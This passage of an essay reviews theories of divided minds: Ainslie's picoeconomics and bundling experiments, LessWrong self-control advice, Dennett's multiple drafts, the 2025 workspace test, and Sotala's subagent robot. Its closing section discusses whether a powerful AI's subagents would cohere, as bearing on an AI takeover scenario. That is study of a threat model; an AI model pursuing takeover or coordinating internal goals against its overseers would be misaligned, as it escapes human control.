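Scott-Kakures doubts that this is enough, following an objection by the philosopher Michael Bratman. My abstaining yesterday is evidence that I will abstain today, but it isn't obviously a reason to do so. A person who consults their record to find out what they will do seems to be predicting rather than deciding. Ainslie would reply that the prediction changes the incentives, because a drinker who expects to stay sober has more to lose by drinking. That explains why the drinker abstains, but it doesn't settle whether abstaining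 is rational.

### Personal rules and what they cost

A personal rule defines which choices belong to the series. Since today's self would always like to claim an exception, the rule has to distinguish acceptable exceptions from excuses. A smoker can allow herself a cigarette on her birthday, because birthdays are rare and she can't invent extra ones. An exception for stress would soon cover most days. This is why Ainslie recommends bright lines, boundaries so clear that nobody can cross one without noticing, such as "no cigarettes" rather than "not too many."

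The same reasoning implies that willpower can do harm. A single lapse matters little in itself, but it gives the person reason to expect that later selves will probably give in. The right-hand column of the table then applies, where waiting today is worth only 77.2 and giving in is worth 93.9. Clinicians have seen this in relapsing addicts and dieters and call it the abstinence violation effect. To protect the rest of their self-control, people may declare the area where they failed a special case. A student who loses their nerve once may decide that they can't speak in class, and from then on they no longer have any resolve to draw on there.

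People who depend on rules also have a motive not to notice lapses, which may be how money disappears from a strict budget. Rules work best when it is easy to tell whether they have been kept, so they push people towards goals they can count. It is easier to check each day whether one is saving money than whether one is enjoying one's friendships enough. A person can therefore become a miser through self-control. Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that an alcoholic who is very rigid when sober may be better off bingeing occasionally than always obeying the rules.

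### Do people bundle their choices?

In experiments by Kirby and Guastello, students chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, either once a week for five weeks or once for all five weeks. They chose the larger rewards more often when one choice covered all five weeks. Ainslie and Monterosso found the same in eight rats working for sugar water, all of which tolerated more delay when one choice fixed the next three rewards.

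A bundle of five rewards is also a bigger prize than one reward, and people discount big prizes less steeply, so size could explain the effect of bundling. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, ruled this out by keeping the totals constant. They asked 252 adults online to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, paid in one, three or nine instalments. Among the 222 who passed the attention checks, the average delay at which the two options seemed equally good was 266 days for a single payment, 443 for three instalments and 715 for nine. Exponential discounting predicts 266 days in every case. Mazur's formula, starting from 266 days for a single payment, predicts about 407 for three instalments and 653 for nine. The averages are close to these predictions, but individuals varied so much that Stein and Madden couldn't establish that the predictions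 and results were equivalent.

These experiments support Ainslie's arithmetic, but they don't test the bargain, because the first choice was binding in all of them, whereas in the bargain later selves remain free to defect. Kirby and Guastello came closer to testing it by suggesting to some students that their first choice would probably predict their later ones, and Hofmeyr and colleagues did the same with smokers. According to a systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, the suggestion reduced discounting in both studies, and a binding choice reduced it more. Stein and Madden add that the suggestion's effect in Kirby and Guastello's study was significant for food but not for money.

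Ainslie concedes that the results haven't been dramatic. In another experiment, 200 adults did long, boring tasks a week apart, and they showed little awareness that what they did the first time would predict what they did the second time. He replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't see their stated intentions as resolutions. That may be right, but the central idea of his theory still has much weaker support than the discount curve does.

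### Impatience or bad arithmetic?

Researchers have also questioned the curve itself. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested whether people produce hyperbolic answers because delayed payments are hard to evaluate. They had people value ordinary delayed payments and also immediate payments described in a way that required the same kind of calculation, with the amount shrinking exponentially. Impatience can't affect the value people put on the immediate payments, but the hyperbolic pattern was nearly identical for both kinds. The pattern was also associated with inconsistent choices and with uncertainty about the answer, and it grew when the researchers made the problems more complex. In an earlier version, *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), they concluded that mistakes in evaluating delayed payments would make people choose hyperbolically even if their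 underlying discounting were exponential.

Someone who can't work out what forty successive cuts of 10% do to $100 may settle on a figure somewhere in the middle. They will then value near payments too little and distant ones too much, which looks like steep discounting followed by hardly any. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) presents a model of this kind, which predicts the opposite distortion when people instead have to name the delay at which a later payment is worth a given sum today. The paper argues that the usual valuation tasks exaggerate hyperbolic discounting, but it does not attribute all of it to complexity.

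This is a serious problem for the evidence from hypothetical money, including the answers from Ainslie's audiences. It may also affect Stein and Madden's results, because nine instalments are harder to evaluate than one payment. It weakens the animal experiments much less, since the animals chose between amounts of food after delays of a few seconds. Difficulty with arithmetic also doesn't explain why a pigeon would block its own later choice.

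Ainslie also accepts that an exponential curve better fits the financial preferences that about half of adults report. He thinks these adults discounted hyperbolically as children and learned to compensate. Studies of children and animals make this plausible, but the explanation also allows him to count the exponential half as evidence of successful bargaining.

### Resolve and suppression

For decades Ainslie used "willpower" to mean only the bargaining described above. By 2021 he had come to see this bargaining, which he calls resolve, as one of two methods. The other is suppression. He compares them to two ways a faction in a legislature can protect an unpopular measure. It can attach the measure to a larger, more popular bill, as a person using resolve attaches today's choice to a valuable series. Or it can use its control of the floor to ignore the opposition, as a person using suppression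 keeps their attention off the temptation and avoids reconsidering. Suppression takes effort and rarely lasts, since people keep asking themselves whether the effort is worthwhile.

Ainslie thinks resolve becomes effortless once a person is sure of keeping to it. He cites studies of smokers who always abstain in one setting, Orthodox Jews on the Sabbath and flight attendants during flights. Neither group felt any urge to smoke in that setting, though both had strong urges the rest of the time. The Sabbath is the better example, since an airline's ban doesn't depend on anyone's resolve. In *Resolve is always effortful*, Massin and Gauchot (2021) accept Ainslie's distinction between resolve and suppression but argue that his effortless cases are habits left behind by earlier resolve. Part of the disagreement is about words, since Ainslie regards such habits as a form of willpower that nothing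 currently challenges. He also proposes a way to test whether resolve reduces the need for suppression. If it does, people who rely on resolve should wait just as long with less activity in the brain regions that suppression uses.

### From Ainslie's book to LessWrong

*Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics* (2009), by the LessWrong user ciphergoth, introduced the theory to the forum. Ciphergoth described it as the first account they had read that set out a mechanism for akrasia. The post compares a future change of preference to a pill that will turn whoever takes it into a murderer. Someone who knew they would have to take the pill might get themselves locked up first, much as an alcoholic might move to a town where nobody sells alcohol.

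A commenter objected that akrasia means acting against one's better judgment, whereas Ainslie describes people whose preferences change. Scott-Kakures makes the same point about the novelist John Cheever, who woke at three in the morning feeling guilty about his drinking and reached for the whiskey at noon. If Cheever really prefers whiskey at noon, he isn't acting against his judgment at noon. Ainslie's answer is that the drinker's belief that abstaining is better is itself a weak personal rule, which failed this time. Many people would say they know they are making a mistake while they make it, and Sotala's subagents, which bid against each other at a single moment, fit that experience better.

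Two later posts turned the theory into advice. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander describes playing a computer game at midnight when he has work the next day. Ten more minutes always seem worth it. His solution is to decide earlier in the evening that he will stop at midnight. Midnight is what Ainslie calls a bright line. Alexander calls it a Schelling point, an option that stands out so much that people can converge on it without discussion. If he plays past it, no later stopping time will be as convincing, so he is choosing between stopping at midnight and playing all night.

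Zvi Mowshowitz's *How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT* (2011) applies timeless decision theory to dieting. In this theory, proposed by Yudkowsky, an agent should choose as though it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that the procedure runs. A dieter deciding whether to eat a slice of cake is thus also deciding for every later occasion when he will reason in the same way. This offers a reply to Bratman, because today's choice is no longer just evidence about the later ones. In Ainslie's theory, a lapse does its damage when the person remembers it, whereas in timeless decision theory a slice of cake that the dieter will forget by morning counts as much as any other. Neither the diet nor the lost weight can test this difference.

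### Eby's objection

PJ Eby, who coaches people on procrastination, thought this advice was aimed at the wrong level. In the comments on the 2009 post, he compared it to steering a car from the back seat with ropes tied to the front wheels. In his experience, chronic procrastinators are mostly avoiding something unpleasant. An unfinished task makes them feel bad, they come to associate the feeling with the task, and then they invent reasons why the work would be hard. His remedy is to notice how the body reacts to the thought of the task, such as with a clenched stomach, and to try different techniques until the thought no longer causes that reaction. Elsewhere he argued that one could fit Ainslie's model to a technique that works, but would struggle to predict the technique from the model in advance.

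Another user replied that Eby should read the book, since he knew only a summary and a few articles, and the theory goes well beyond the discount curve. Others pointed out that pleasure matters too. One enjoyed sleeping but still stayed up late because reading was more enjoyable. Eby answered that this might be akrasia but wasn't what he meant by procrastination.

The objection is too strong as a general charge. Ainslie's model predicted that bundling would make people and rats more patient, and it did. The model can also accommodate unpleasant feelings, since Ainslie treats quick relief from something unpleasant as another smaller, sooner reward. But Eby is right about treatment. The theory offers no way to make a task less unpleasant, and Stein and Madden note that clinicians can't change when the benefits of diet and exercise arrive, whereas experimenters can change when payments do. Eby's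 evidence is his experience with clients, which nobody else can check.

A much later post, *Does internal bargaining and geometric rationality explain ADHD & OCD?*, illustrates how easily the theory fits things after the fact. It treats self-control as bargaining among subagents, including a person's selves at different times, and impulsiveness as a failure to agree. The text includes an instruction to the AI model Claude to list the main features of ADHD and explain how the theory accounts for them. The list that follows explains everything from distractibility to intense focus. A commenter replied that their own plans fail because they imagine the good results, become excited, and then run into unpleasant details, not because a bargain has broken down. When told not to take the word "subagents" so literally, the commenter answered that bargaining requires parties with preferences and beliefs,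 and that without them the theory is only the claim that parts interact and sometimes make a mess.

### Picoeconomics and AI agency

Almost all of this concerns human self-control. The exception is Ngo, who lists picoeconomics among the mathematical frameworks he is trying to extend in his search for a theory of agents at every scale. In the same comment, he also lists active inference (a theory of agents as systems that minimize prediction error) and geometric rationality. In his example, an agent chooses between $5 and $10. One subagent works out what happens if the agent takes the $5, and another works out what happens if the agent takes the $10. He thinks the agent will choose correctly only if the two subagents reason about each other in the right way.

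Ngo's two subagents exist at the same time and evaluate different actions, while Ainslie's interests take turns and pursue different rewards. Extending Ainslie's theory to Ngo's subagents would also require a new source of conflict. Ainslie's selves bargain because hyperbolic discounting makes them disagree, and he and Monterosso say that exponential discounters would have no reason to make personal rules. An AI that discounts exponentially, or not at all, would have no conflict with its later selves unless its goals changed for some other reason.

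## Dennett's multiple drafts and the workspace model

Minsky and Ainslie try to explain how a divided mind acts. Dennett asks how a brain that does many things at once can seem to have a single stream of experience. His model involves no bargaining and offers little explanation of akrasia. Dennett's work matters to the forum debate because the subagents in Sotala's model communicate through consciousness, so Sotala needs some theory of what consciousness is.

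### The Cartesian theater

Descartes thought that signals from the senses met at the pineal gland, in the middle of the brain, and there reached an immaterial mind. Few scientists still believe this, but in *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne argue that many still picture a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner viewer. They call this place the Cartesian theater. The idea raises the problem of the homunculus regress, and it also implies that people experience events in the order their signals arrive there.

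Different parts of the brain detect shape, colour and motion at different times. Signal A may reach one part before signal B but another part after it. The order of arrival can't determine which event the person experiences first unless signals become conscious on reaching one particular part. Dennett and Kinsbourne refer their readers to Minsky on this point.

In the multiple drafts model, once part of the brain has detected a feature, nothing has to detect it again. For hundreds of milliseconds, processes all over the brain add to, revise and overwrite the resulting contents. Some contents fade without a trace, while others affect what the person remembers, says or does. Asking someone what they saw produces one version, and asking a little later may produce another. No version is the true record of what they experienced. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare this to a document that circulates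 by email while its author keeps changing it. If most of the readers who matter have read an early draft, the choice of which draft counts as the published one is fairly arbitrary.

The brain can also represent events in a different order than it learns of them. In 1815, British soldiers died at New Orleans about two weeks after diplomats in Belgium had signed a truce. Suppose the commander in Calcutta hears of the battle on day 35 and of the truce on day 40. He can tell from the dates on the letters that the truce came first, without having them delivered again in the right order.

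### The spot that changes colour

If a screen briefly shows a spot in one place and then another spot nearby, people see a single spot move. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau tried it, with 200 milliseconds between the onset of a red spot and that of a green one. People saw the red spot start moving and abruptly turn green about halfway across. This effect, called color phi, is puzzling because the brain can't know that the spot will turn green until the green spot appears, by which time the change already seems to have happened.

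Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two explanations. In the "Stalinesque" one, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain holds back the red spot until the green one arrives, makes up what happened in between, and only then presents the sequence to consciousness, so the person accurately remembers a false experience. In the "Orwellian" one, named after the ministry that rewrites history in *1984*, the person consciously sees two stationary spots, but the brain replaces that memory before they can report it.

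Measuring reaction times would not decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque explanations. Suppose people have to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect them to press it about as quickly when a green spot follows as when none does. That leaves no room for a 200-millisecond delay, which seems to favour the Orwellian explanation. But a defender of the Stalinesque one can answer that the brain triggered the press before the person was conscious of the spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "a difference that makes no difference", since both explanations then predict the same button press and report, and the person can't tell from the inside which is true.

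In their own account, the brain simply concludes that a spot moved and changed colour, and this conclusion governs what the person says and remembers. The brain doesn't need to fill in the missing images because there is no inner observer to see them. With a somewhat longer gap between the spots, people do report seeing a red spot, then a green one, and then realizing that the first must have moved. In that case there is a fact about the order of their experiences, because that order shows up in what they notice and report.

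The weak step is the inference from "nobody could tell" to "there is no fact", since an experience might occur and leave no trace. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that, without a theater, nothing in the brain could make it true that the experience came before or after the revision. But a theory that identified consciousness with a particular kind of brain event would supply such a fact, and the global workspace model is roughly that kind of theory.

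### Who took what from whom

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain is a society of unconscious specialists sharing a global workspace, which can broadcast its contents to all of them. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2001) developed a version based on brain anatomy, with a major role for the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In their version, a content becomes conscious when attention amplifies the activity of the neurons representing it until many neurons across the brain are active together. Workspace theorists call this sudden amplification "ignition". The content is then available for memory, evaluation and deliberate action.

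A LessWrong commenter told Sotala that part of his model sounded "lifted wholly from Dennett's work". Sotala answered that he had taken the workspace from Stanislas Dehaene, and that Dehaene and Dennett both got the idea from Baars. He had liked Dennett's book and used one of its terms, heterophenomenology, which means treating people's reports as evidence of how things seem to them without assuming the reports are correct. But he thought the book had "aged somewhat badly". Dennett had argued that nobody could show a central location of consciousness by experiment, even in principle, and Sotala had since read Dehaene, "who had done exactly that".

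Sotala is right that Baars came first, but Dennett tells the history differently. In *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?* (2000), Dennett credits Baars with describing a "gathering consensus" three years before the multiple drafts book. He traces the central idea to 1959, when the computer scientist John McCarthy commented on Pandemonium, an early design for a program made of competing "demons". McCarthy suggested that conscious thought might be what the demons shout for one another to hear. Dennett says the same idea was central to multiple drafts, but he doesn't say he got it from Baars.

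Dennett endorsed Dehaene's work rather than treating it as a refutation, and offered "fame in the brain" as a better metaphor than his own drafts. On this view, contents become conscious by gaining influence over the rest of the brain from where they already are, as a person can become famous without moving. Fame requires an audience that knows about the famous person, which threatens a regress of knowers inside the brain. Dennett therefore softened the metaphor to "clout" and described the inner parts as stupid enough that machines could eventually replace them. Minsky stopped the regress in the same way.

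Dennett illustrates the point with Jim, a first-time novelist who is about to appear on the cover of *Time* and on Oprah Winfrey's show. Then an earthquake destroys San Francisco and nobody pays attention to anything else for a month. Jim has everything that normally makes someone famous, but he doesn't become famous, because fame consists of its usual consequences. Dennett thinks consciousness also consists of its usual effects, so a content can't be conscious for a few milliseconds if it has none of them.

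Dehaene's broadcast network extends across much of the brain and contains no viewer, so finding it doesn't refute Dennett's main claim. But Sotala's criticism does count against a narrower claim Dennett and Kinsbourne made in 1992, that no functional difference could justify drawing the line between unconscious and conscious processing at one moment rather than another. Ignition, if it exists, is such a difference, and by 2000 Dennett accepted that there were "important bifurcations or thresholds". If ignition marks consciousness, then the Orwellian explanation of color phi is right when the stationary red spot triggers ignition first, and the Stalinesque one is right when only the edited sequence does. Dennett could still object that an ignition with no lasting effects would be like Jim's cancelled publicity.

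The philosopher Ned Block denied that there was a consensus. His *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001) distinguishes three concepts of consciousness and argues that researchers who seemed to agree may have been discussing different things. Block separates experience from global availability, which allows for experiences that people don't know they are having. Dennett asks what would make such a state an experience. Brain recordings can't easily settle this dispute, since they show what information is present and where, and both sides can accept those findings.

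### The 2025 test

Dehaene's claims about the workspace's location and timing are easier to test. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) compared his theory with integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories, including Dehaene, agreed in advance with neutral researchers on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams then did the experiments.

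The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for particular targets. The researchers recorded brain activity with fMRI in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients. All the images were easy to see, so neither side could blame a failure on a faint stimulus.

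| | Global workspace | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content should be | Prefrontal cortex must carry it | Mostly the back of the cortex |
| How it should last | Brief ignition when the image appears and again when it disappears | Sustained activity for as long as the image is visible |
| Which areas should synchronize | Prefrontal cortex with areas that recognize categories | Areas within the back of the cortex, throughout |

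A classifier using signals from electrodes at the back of the brain could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy for roughly as long as the image was visible. With prefrontal electrodes, it was about 70% accurate, and the signal lasted only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The prefrontal cortex carried almost no information about which way a face was turned, although participants could plainly see it. The ignition that workspace theory predicts when an image disappears was generally missing. The results also counted against the other theory, because the back of the cortex didn't show the sustained synchronization that it requires.

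*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) points out that insensitive equipment can't explain the missing ignition, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared, and other areas responded when the images disappeared. Ferrante and colleagues nevertheless declined to name a winner, and each camp has published its own interpretation. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues set out a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

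The 2025 experiment tested where and when the brain activity occurs, and workspace theorists could revise those details while keeping the idea of broadcasting. Sotala's model relies only on that idea, so the result barely weakens the model, but doesn't support it either.

### A robot that avoids catastrophes

After its introduction, Sotala's sequence *Multiagent Models of Mind* summarizes Dehaene's book *Consciousness and the Brain*. The next post uses the book's workspace model to explain Internal Family Systems (IFS), a therapy Sotala had previously dismissed as nonsense. He imagines designing a robot and tries to show that something like the therapy's "parts" could arise from ordinary machine learning.

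The robot learns by trial and error, but some errors would destroy it. It therefore keeps a permanent record of the situations that came just before past injuries, an idea Sotala takes from Lipton and colleagues. It uses this record to train a "fear model" to recognize similar situations, such as being about to touch a hot stove. By the time the fear model reacts, though, the robot is already in danger. So Sotala adds a "manager", which learns which actions tend to set off the fear model and blocks them. If the fear model goes off anyway, a "firefighter" does whatever will stop the alarm. Both are protectors in the IFS sense, and they protect a person from "exiles", parts that hold the memory of something the person once couldn't cope with.

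All of these subagents work through the workspace by voting at each step for what it should contain. The robot picks one candidate at random, with chances proportional to the votes. It acts on an intention only if that intention stays in the workspace for several steps, so other subagents can easily block it. Suppose, for illustration, that three steps are enough and the intention to cook gets 8 of 10 votes at each step. It survives all three with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. If a manager adds 10 votes for a distraction at each step, the intention has 8 of 20 votes, and its chance of surviving falls to 0.4³, or about 6%.

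The subagents can't see one another, only what appears in the workspace. The robot's planner has few votes of its own, so it may repeatedly try to start a task without discovering what is stopping it. To the robot, this could feel like forgetfulness or a mysterious lack of interest. The protectors also learn to silence the fear model, which isn't the same as avoiding danger. In Sotala's example, the robot becomes afraid of the stove while making breakfast, and a firefighter calms it with pictures of beautiful robots. It then becomes afraid of wasting the day, and another firefighter calms that fear with more pictures.

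### The narrator

Sotala comes closest to Dennett in giving the robot another subagent, which narrates what the robot does. This narrator has access to intentions and actions but not to the subagents behind them, so it reports something like "I, Robby the Robot, made breakfast".

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) compares the self to an object's centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps people predict when the chair will tip over, but it isn't a piece of the chair, and looking for the atom it is made of would be a mistake. Dennett then imagines a machine that writes novels and begins one with "Call me Gilbert." He puts the machine on wheels and gives it a camera. If someone hits it with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit with a bat in the story. If someone shuts it in a closet, it calls for help, and afterwards it sends a thank-you note signed "Gilbert".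 The idea of Gilbert helps people make sense of the machine, but no self inside it is writing the story.

Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, agrees with Dennett that there is no theater but objects that his narrator does nothing. She compares a person to a ship whose crew takes readings and plots its position on a map, which a computer uses to choose a heading. Like the map, a person's running account of themselves brings scattered information together and helps determine what they do next. Robby's narrator resembles Ismael's map because its reports go into the workspace and into memory, where other subagents can use them. Dennett later moved in this direction too, describing in 2000 coalitions of contents that stay in control long enough to act as an executive.

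Sotala told the commenter that he would refer to Dennett later in the series, which goes on to include a post on the construction of the self. Minsky (2005) had already quoted Dennett in a draft chapter, *The Self*, on the homunculus regress and on people as novelists whose main character is themselves.

Dennett's essay also raises a problem for IFS. He asks whether Sybil, a patient whose many personalities became famous, and an eager therapist had innocently invented them together. He decides this is too sceptical, because in some cases two or three personalities seem to have existed before therapy began. A reader of Sotala's post similarly suspected that the mind makes up its subpersonalities when someone asks about them. Eby replied that, if so, a model without subagents should produce the same results with fewer complications.

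### Mini-people

Eby's main objection was that "dividing people into lots of mini-people isn't a reduction", so it explains nothing. Sotala answered that he had spent several thousand words building a version without mini-people. His subagents are closer to simple learning systems, each of which tries to achieve or prevent something by sending contents to consciousness and learns from whether that works.

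Eby still saw no need for parts with goals. What IFS calls a firefighter looked to him like ordinary reinforcement, in which people repeat whatever brings quick relief. He also described once believing, without realizing it, that any serious project had to be stressful. Trying to calm down made him feel worse because calm conflicted with that belief. Such a belief only produces judgments that other parts of the brain act on. It has no goals, and a person can change it without negotiating with it.

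Sotala's reply answers the charge of regress, since a manager that predicts alarms is much simpler than a person. Eby's objection is stronger against the therapy, in which people talk to their parts, consider the parts' worries and try to win their trust. Sotala suggests that parts can seem like people because the brain reuses its machinery for understanding other people. He experiences his own parts mostly as bodily sensations and "shards of desire".

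There isn't yet enough evidence to decide between them. Sotala admits that there is "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for IFS beyond a few pilot studies. He believes in it mainly because he kept running into things that he later learned it predicted. Readers also reported successes. One identified the firefighters that were using food to suppress feelings, then kept to a diet for 50 days. But Eby had warned in another discussion that people can make almost any model of the brain come true by acting as if it were true. If he is right, such successes may show that the method helps, but not that the parts exist.

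### Would an AI stay divided?

In December 2023, Sotala added a post to the sequence about what multi-agent views of mind imply for an AI takeover. A commenter agreed that a powerful AI would probably start out with many subagents, but thought enough training might make them cohere, perhaps because the one with the most stable goals would win. Sotala thought training could remove outright contradictions between their models or goals, but he saw no way that "a realistically feasible mind would stop being made up of different subagents".

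One of his reasons is specialization. A system that designs nanotechnology and one that reasons about people may overlap, but keeping them separate is more efficient. His other reason is bandwidth. One hypothesis is that people are slow to make unfamiliar decisions because the brain's memory networks have to take turns sending evidence through a few narrow channels. Digital processors also have limits, so any mind with a lot of knowledge would do better to run many processes in parallel.

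Another commenter suggested that the subagents could run internal prediction markets, in which some would profit by exploiting inconsistencies elsewhere in the mind. Sotala agreed, but pointed out that such a mind would still have subagents. The commenter then proposed a mind with one central planner. Only the planner would have long-term goals, and it would give the other parts small tasks, much as a biologist uses the AI program AlphaFold to predict how a protein folds. The commenter granted that this mind might be less efficient, but thought it might pursue a stable goal more consistently.

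They are partly talking about different things. Sotala counts each memory network as a subagent because it holds its own considerations, and in that sense a large mind is almost inevitably divided. But a company with separate engineering and sales departments can still carry out a single plan. For a takeover, it matters more whether the parts have different goals and can block one another, as Robby's managers block the planner. Limited bandwidth is no reason to expect that kind of conflict, and Sotala had already acknowledged that training could remove the worst of it.
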